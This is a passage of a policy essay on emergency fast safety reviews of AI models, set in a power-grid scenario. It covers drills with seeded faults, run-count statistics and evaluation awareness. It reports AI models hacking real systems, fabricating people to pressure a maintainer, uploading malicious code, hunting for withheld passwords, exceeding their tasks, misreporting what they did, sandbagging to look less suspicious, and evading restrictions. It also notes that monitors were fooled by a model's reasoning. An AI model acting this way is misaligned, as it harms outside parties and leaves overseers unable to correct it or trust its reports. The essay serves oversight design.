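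When several scenarios fit one combination, Mengesha and colleagues mostly choose the most severe, but drills should sometimes use milder ones. The 2009 flu pandemic was much milder than officials had feared, and officials who rehearse only disasters get no practice in deciding that there is time for the full review.

The method is still largely untested. The pilot rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, and the research team assigned the ratings itself. Rating all 65 across the 28 scenarios would take one person 1,820 assessments. Mengesha and colleagues say their rankings are tentative, but in the pilot the capabilities that helped in the most scenarios were mobilising institutions and coordinating with other countries. They recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis beforehand, which would also address the confusion over roles found in Pegasus.

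### Running the drill

A small office independent of the review team, the ministry and the AI companies should organise the drill. It keeps a stock of test models, some with deliberate faults, and picks one at random. In a power-grid drill, a faulty model might damage one make of controller, help an outsider who poses as an engineer, or access systems without permission. Before the drill, the office has to confirm that all the faulty models misbehave and none of the others do. Otherwise, the scores won't reliably measure performance.

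The drill should start without warning. Participants in Cygnus had months of notice, and some used it to write the plans that the exercise was supposed to test. The organisers might instead call at 4 p.m. on a Friday in a month that only they know. They should say at once that it is a drill, because an official who believes the grid is failing might take real action. The test models should stay inside the isolated environment throughout.

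The clock starts with that call, so the result includes the time the company takes to grant access. It stops at a fixed deadline, perhaps four days later, when the official has to decide based on whatever the reviewers have found. If the reviewers can't tell whether the model is safe, they should say so, and the organisers should count such answers separately. Otherwise a team could avoid recording a miss by never reaching a conclusion.

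A surprise drill delays the team's other reviews. After a four-day drill, a team that is normally busy 90% of the time would need about 36 days to catch up. If a manager finds drills too disruptive, the team is probably also too busy to handle a real emergency.

Realistic drills produce very little data. Four drills a year, with a fault in about half of them, give about two seeded faults a year. If the reviewers catch all n faults, the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

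1 − 0.05^(1/n)

To learn faster, the organisers could also slip one test model a month into the team's ordinary queue and have the reviewers record a verdict from the short review before starting the full one. If about half of those models were faulty, the team would face roughly eight seeded faults a year.

| Seeded faults, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 1 year of drills alone |
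| 8 | 31% | 1 year with both |
| 30 | 10% | nearly 4 years with both |
| 59 | 5% | more than 7 years with both |

These extra models also lengthen the queue for ordinary reviews, and after four years the earliest results will concern models and tests that nobody uses any more. How far to trust a verdict at a given miss rate is a separate question, but a team with no record can't begin to answer it.

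### Why the official has to take part

A drill that ends with the reviewers' report leaves out the decision that follows. That step failed before the Challenger launch, when managers overruled their engineers. It also took up three days of the 11-day review in the earlier example. If rehearsal cut that to one day, for instance by settling beforehand who must be consulted, it would save $100 million at $50 million per day of delay, without changing the tests.

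Overruling matters even more than delay. Suppose the official overrides a share r of the reviewers' refusals. The chance that a serious defect actually keeps the model out is then not q but

q × (1 − r)

The 11-day review caught 60% of serious defects and saved $600 million on average, while the delay cost $550 million. If the official overrides one refusal in four, the review keeps out only 45% of defective models and saves $450 million. That is less than the delay costs, so the public would have been better off with a waiver. With these numbers, the review is worth its delay only if the official overrides fewer than about one refusal in 12.

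The official who would decide in a real emergency, or the deputy on duty that weekend, should also decide in the drill. Someone playing the grid operator should phone every few hours with the number of homes that have lost power and ask for the model. At the deadline, the official chooses release, provisional release or refusal and writes down the reasons. The organisers wait until then to reveal whether the model had a fault. If the official overrode a correct refusal, the written reasons show whether the report was unclear, the tests seemed unconvincing or the pressure was too great.

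A drill can't reproduce that pressure in full. Refusing a test model doesn't embarrass a government or leave anyone without power, so an official has almost nothing to lose personally from hearing "no" (N in the earlier formula is close to zero). An official who overrides refusals even in a drill will very likely do so in an emergency, but one who accepts them in a drill may still override them in a real blackout.

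### Results and repairs

The organisers should publish misses and false alarms together, as counts rather than percentages while the numbers are small. False alarms are easy to neglect because they look like caution, but they can cancel out a review's benefit. Suppose 98% of models are sound, 10% of those sound models fail the 11-day review, and each failure delays release by another ten days while reviewers find out that nothing is wrong. That adds $49 million to the average cost, almost all of the $50 million the review saved compared with a waiver.

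Some details should stay secret, because an attacker could use knowledge of which faults the reviewers miss. The public version could give the counts and the time each step took, while the official, the reviewers and whoever oversees them see the rest. The Covid inquiry allows a similar exception for national security.

But its deadlines are too slow for AI. At the pace METR recently measured, an evaluation suite might last only about six months, so an action plan that took six months could describe repairs to tests reviewers had already replaced. The Scottish Government (2026) notes that the inquiry also wants a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, but an AI review team would see several generations of models in that time. Two weeks for the results and a month for the plan seem more suitable. For the grid, the plan might look like this, with invented entries.

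| Problem in the drill | Who repairs it | Due after |
|---|---|---|
| Company took 19 hours to grant access instead of two | Company's head of legal affairs | 2 weeks |
| Deputy minister did not know she could refuse | Ministry's most senior civil servant | 1 week |
| Reviewers missed damage to one make of controller | Engineer in charge of the simulated substation | 8 weeks |
| Two reviewers had lost their clearances | Head of the review team | 12 weeks |

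The drill office should publish each due date and whether the work was finished, and send overdue items to the people who fund the review team. Otherwise the plan could be neglected, as Britain's flu readiness board was. The office should also plant the kind of fault that reviewers missed in a later drill, but in a different form, so that they can't pass by recognising the old one.

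## When a fast verdict can be trusted

A verdict can be credible in two senses. It can be accurate, meaning that a model the reviewers pass is safe enough to use (premise 3). It can also have authority, meaning that the people in charge will act on it even when it is a refusal (premise 4). The minister in the grid example needs both. An accurate refusal does no good if the letter goes out anyway, and a minister who always obeys the reviewers will connect a dangerous model to the grid whenever they wrongly pass one.

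### How many runs a review needs

An AI model may behave differently when given the same task twice, so reviewers repeat tests to find behaviour that occurs only occasionally. A short review leaves time for fewer repeats.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that in 10 of those runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had seen no clearer example of a model using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do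 so.

Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%. As with a rare side effect in a vaccine trial, the chance that n independent runs all miss behaviour with rate r is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If the behaviour appears in 8.2% of runs, reviewers would miss it 43% of the time with ten runs and 18% of the time with twenty. They would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The 8.2% is an average over very different models, though. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none.

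| Runs counted | Share with unsanctioned action | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 (8.2%) | 43% | about 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) | 10% | about 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 75% | about 103 |

A team that planned 35 runs based on the average would do more runs than it needed for Mythos 5 and far too few for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers can't know beforehand which of the two a new model resembles.

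The rule of three, the formula used for drills, also gives an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour here. After n independent runs without misbehaviour, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) After 100 clean runs, the rate could still be 3%. If the operator then used the model for one repair at each of 300 substations, nine repairs could go wrong. To reduce that to one, the reviewers would need 900 clean runs, or three for every substation.

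More computers let reviewers do many runs at once, but they don't make any single run shorter. In a set of hacking incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A review with two days for testing has time for only one round of 34-hour runs, so reviewers who saw something odd in the results couldn't change the test and repeat it.

The 8.2% figure is not a reliable forecast for the grid model. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the task as having no permitted solution, although models also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The runs weren't fully independent, because some models found and reused accounts that earlier models had left behind. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

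Reviewers also have to notice the behaviour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so it learned of the behaviour from a general security alert about data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. If reviewers notice only half of the bad runs, they will detect the behaviour in 4.1% of runs instead of 8.2%, and they will need about 72 runs instead of 35.

### A hurried verdict and its correction

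On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems in three incidents during hacking tests. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic had hurriedly searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and overlooked some that also had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident among those. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

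Haste affected the judgement as well as the search. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, largely because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. It later reran the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and examined their internal activity. It concluded that they had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the reruns it usually kept attacking when there were clearer signs that the network was real, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

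Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. Reviewers with one day for analysis would be tempted to do the same, since a model's written reasoning is the quickest evidence to read. Automated monitors can make the same mistake. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that the network was simulated.

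More time before release might not have helped, however. In its ordinary pre-release tests, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the company says its auditing gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Its evaluators had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. A team with six weeks and the same tests would probably have missed the problem too.

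### Tests that the model recognises

All this arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That may be false if the model has *evaluation awareness*, meaning it recognises that someone is testing it.

Researchers measure this ability by showing a model transcripts from tests and from real use and asking it which are which. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. In 2025 Needham and colleagues tried nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts, and the best scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and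 the newest Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models each scored highest in their family.

The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues changed the transcripts and chose the questions separately for each model. The scores also measure only what a model can do when asked, so they don't show whether it considers the possibility of a test unprompted, or acts differently if it does.

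According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that it privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) point out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that this happened most in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those in which a model might resist being shut down. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

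Suppose the grid model would misbehave in 8.2% of real runs but never when it recognises a test, which is the worst case. If it recognises a share a of the tests, reviewers will see misbehaviour at the rate

(1 − a) × r

If the model recognises 29% of the tests, the visible rate falls to 5.8% and the reviewers need about 50 runs instead of 35. If it recognises 90%, they need about 365. If it recognises every test, no number of runs is enough, because adding runs only lowers the 3/n rule's upper limit on the rate in tests the model recognises, which is the wrong quantity. More runs reduce the error due to chance, but not an error that is the same in every run.

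The worst case may be far from the truth. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, rose modestly, and deception hardly changed. The technology site All Things How reports a larger effect on deception in Claude Opus 4.7. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, so they might have behaved better on a real network.

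Reviewers could reduce the problem by testing the new model on real repair requests from the grid operator's engineers. The operator could record these during ordinary months, keeping all the typing errors and missing details. Reviewers could also suppress the signals of awareness, as Anthropic did, if the company gives them access to the model's internal activity. Both methods take time to set up, so reviewers should set them up before an emergency.

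### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of its abilities might do badly on purpose, as some models in AISI's auditing game were trained to do. Researchers have so far seen only hints of this behaviour in real models.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risk that Mythos Preview would act against its developer's intentions, describes one transcript of this kind. The model had several answers to a research task, all with unfairly good scores, and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. Anthropic considers deliberate underperformance unlikely elsewhere, but can't rule it out in tests of whether the model could carry out a secret side task unnoticed. One reason it gives for doubting that the model underperformed is that scores on those tests rose plausibly from one model generation to the next, and the right amount of progress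 would have been hard to fake. But the older Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on two other tests of covert ability, which surprised Anthropic.

If a model consistently underperforms, a thousand runs will give the same low score as ten, but the official may trust the score more because its margins of error are narrower. Reviewers would learn more by using the time to try a different method, such as the brief retraining that brought out hidden ability in the auditing game.

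### A model that would gain from the emergency

Suppose a model had an aim of its own that access to the grid's controls would serve. An emergency would get it access that nobody would otherwise give it, after a review of four days instead of six weeks. If it could tell when the review would end and which tests to expect, it would only have to behave well until then.

This is hypothetical, and Anthropic, for example, found no significant evidence of coherent hidden aims in Mythos Preview. But the precautions require little effort. The reviewers could prepare many more tests than they need, keep them out of any company's training data, and draw a random selection when the emergency comes. They could also keep testing at random times after release, so that the review has no set end date.

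The model under review should also have no part in deciding how urgent the review is. An understaffed operator might ask it how soon the region will lose power, and its answer would then set c, the daily harm from delay, on which the case for haste depends. Engineers should make that estimate themselves or use a model from another company. If the attackers are using AI, investigators should check whether the company offering the repair model also built the model the attackers are using.

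### Anthropic's 24-hour review

The closest published example of a very fast safety review is the 24-hour check that Anthropic introduced for Mythos Preview. The company had previously let its staff use a new model as soon as training results suggested that it was ready. Because Mythos Preview was so much more capable, Anthropic added the check before letting it work on its own in internal tools, where it might act against the company from within. Anthropic described the check in the model's April 2026 system card, which covers its abilities and risks.

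For those 24 hours, only a small group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, security and the study of models' internal activity ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They searched automatically for bad behaviour, then repeated the search while suppressing the signals of evaluation awareness. They checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities and measured how well it could evade safeguards. They also replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers, and security staff tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or secret cryptographic keys.

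The team found no evidence of coherent hidden aims and recommended going ahead. The model had refused to help steal the weights or keys, even under pressure. The warning signs were that it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks unnoticed and sometimes claimed to have taken steps it had not. Research leaders read the recommendation before lifting the block, so the check was a real release gate, although nobody outside the company had a say.

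The worst behaviour appeared later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Early versions searched computer memory for passwords Anthropic had chosen not to give them. One posted internal material publicly against the user's wishes. Another, asked to stop a single test, stopped every similar test anyone in the company was running. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. It changed the training in response and considers the final model greatly improved.

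Anthropic gives several reasons why the check missed these problems. The team had not rehearsed its tests on an earlier version. Its automated tester had trouble imitating very long working sessions, which worried the company most. A small group of testers couldn't use the model in as many ways as the whole staff later did. And with only 24 hours, the testers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

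Some of the behaviour was also very rare. Attempts to get around restrictions occurred in less than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. By the rule of three, a team would need to examine at least 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Clear attempts to hide misconduct occurred in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's programming tool, so the same chance of seeing one would require more than three million transcripts. Reviewers can't produce and read that many realistic sessions in a day, and probably couldn't in six weeks.

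Anthropic still thinks the check was worth having and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals and more realistic tests. That seems right, because a model that readily agreed to steal its own weights would presumably have failed. For the grid, a pass after one day or four would mean the model had no obvious and frequent faults. It would be little evidence against a fault that occurs in one repair in a thousand.

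### Keeping the fast route for emergencies

Once a four-day review exists, AI companies will ask why they should wait six weeks, and the fast route may become the normal one. Companies already face pressure to review quickly, even without an emergency. According to All Things How, Anthropic showed a near-final draft of its alignment assessment of Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview, which commented that the assessment was written under time pressure and left questions open. Anthropic broadly agreed.

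The waiver inequality can help limit use of the fast route. In the earlier example, each day of delay cost $50 million, so a 7-day review that saved $400 million was better than a 30-day review that saved $600 million. For an ordinary product, delay might cost the public $1 million a day. The 30-day review would then be worth $570 million more than a waiver, and the 7-day review only $393 million more. The two reviews are equally good when a day of delay costs about $8.7 million. A rule could therefore reserve the fast route for cases in which each day of delay would cost the public more than an amount like this, not counting the company's lost sales.

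People would argue about the estimates, so the rule should also require every model that goes through the fast route to complete the full review. A model should lose its approval if the company doesn't cooperate. The fast route would then allow an earlier release without reducing the total cost of review, so companies would have less reason to use it routinely.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

An accurate verdict against release works only if the developer follows it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because of the results of its own safety tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The announcement came at an awkward time for OpenAI, a day before its annual conference for software developers.

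GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved by giving up less easily on hard tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A grid operator would face the same choice, since it wants a model that keeps trying but stays within its permissions.

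The refusal held, at least for the October date, but it wasn't made in an emergency. Nobody would lose power or medical care while waiting, and customers could use the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which had started rolling out in September. Delay mostly cost OpenAI money. The company may even have gained by refusing, because its models had hacked Hugging Face in July and its chief executive had just called for slower AI development, so releasing a more deceptive model would have been embarrassing. In the waiver formula, the personal cost of hearing "no" was low and perhaps negative.

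OpenAI was also the developer, the reviewer and the decision-maker. Its decision shows that a company will sometimes accept bad news from its own staff, but is much weaker evidence that a minister facing an imminent regional blackout would accept it from outside reviewers.

### What makes a refusal hold

No arrangement can force a determined government to obey its reviewers. But some arrangements make ignoring them harder and more visible.

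One named person, with a named deputy, should have the power to decide, and both should know this before any emergency. If several officials can approve the grid model, the operator can ask one after another until somebody says yes. The head of government may still be able to overrule the decision, but would have to do so personally and in writing.

The decider shouldn't also be the person who declares the emergency. Prepared capacity may make emergencies easier to declare, because asking for a fast review sounds more responsible than asking for a waiver. A needless declaration does harm if the fast review is less thorough. With the figures above, giving an ordinary product the 7-day review instead of the 30-day one costs the public $177 million on average. Using the 7-day review instead of a waiver in a real emergency saves $50 million, so one needless declaration outweighs the benefit of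 three genuine ones.

That objection is serious for fast reviews that save time by leaving out tests. It is weaker when preparation removes delay without reducing detection, as in the 11-day review that still found 60% of defects. A needless emergency declaration then mainly wastes the reviewers' time. To discourage such declarations, the law could give the power to declare an emergency to an official with no stake in the model, end each emergency after a few weeks unless that official renews it, and require a published count of declarations.

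Written reasons also matter, if they reach the person making the decision in time. The senior officials who approved Challenger's last flight didn't know that a colleague had waived a formal block on it. In the grid example, the reviewers' report should open with the verdict, the main test result behind it, and the tests they left out. A minister who overrides a refusal should have to respond to those points in writing before the operator connects the model. If the minister argues that the blackout would kill more people than the defect, the public can later judge whether that was true. Sometimes it will be, and an honest override is better than pressing the reviewers to change their verdict.

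Reviewers also need to know that they won't lose their jobs for refusing to approve a model. The protection has to cover budgets and contract renewals as well as dismissal, since a government can get rid of an unwelcome team by letting its funding run out. Appointments and budgets could run for five years, and an outside body could decide any accusation of misconduct. Protected reviewers may become too cautious, because people will blame them for passing a bad model but seldom for delaying a good one. Publishing the false alarms after drills would partly correct this.

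A provisional release should have an expiry date. The operator's access should end automatically on that date unless the decider renews the release, because a date in a letter is easy to forget. The system should let the model finish or safely abandon any repair in progress, then block new ones. The decider should need new evidence from the reviewers to renew the release, because if a signature were enough, the release would soon become permanent.

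### Continued testing and the power to withdraw

Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude from the 24-hour review that tests before deployment can't be the main means of control. They want developers to release models in stages, watch them in use, and seek authorisation repeatedly. A simple calculation supports their conclusion. If 40 engineers each use the grid model for five repairs a day during a two-week provisional release, they will make 2,800 repairs. If none goes wrong, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the fault rate, compared with 3% after 100 clean test runs. Evaluation awareness is also much less of a problem because the work is real.

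That figure holds only if someone would notice a bad repair, and only for repairs like those the engineers chose. The engineers will probably give the model easier repairs first. Unlike faults in a test, faults in live use also harm people who rely on the grid. Even so, two weeks of monitored use can reveal rarer faults than any four-day review can.

Withdrawal must also be fast. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of its alert in July. A model that installs a repair every five minutes would install 12 more in one hour and 30 in two and a half. The duty engineer should therefore have the authority to switch the model off without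 asking the minister, and should practise doing it.

A fast review would still miss some harms because they appear only with time. The narcolepsy cases after Pandemrix became public only after the vaccination campaigns had ended. To test its own methods, Anthropic trained an AI model to put faults into programs only after several working sessions that shared a memory file. The company's pre-release audit did not find the problem, and repeating single-session tests would never have triggered it. The monitoring Anthropic applies to models in use did detect it.

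For the grid, the operator could erase the model's memory every night. The model would forget what it had learned about the substations, but faults that take several sessions to develop would be less likely. Harm could also build slowly if the engineers lose the habit of checking repairs or forget how to do them unaided. Reviewers can look for this by having some engineers do a repair without the model every week.

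Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected outside users, it urged them not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. The minister could set the same limit on a provisional release. The model would install only repairs that an engineer can reverse within the hour, so the operator would keep a copy of each substation's old software. Other repairs would wait for the full review or for an engineer to do them by hand.
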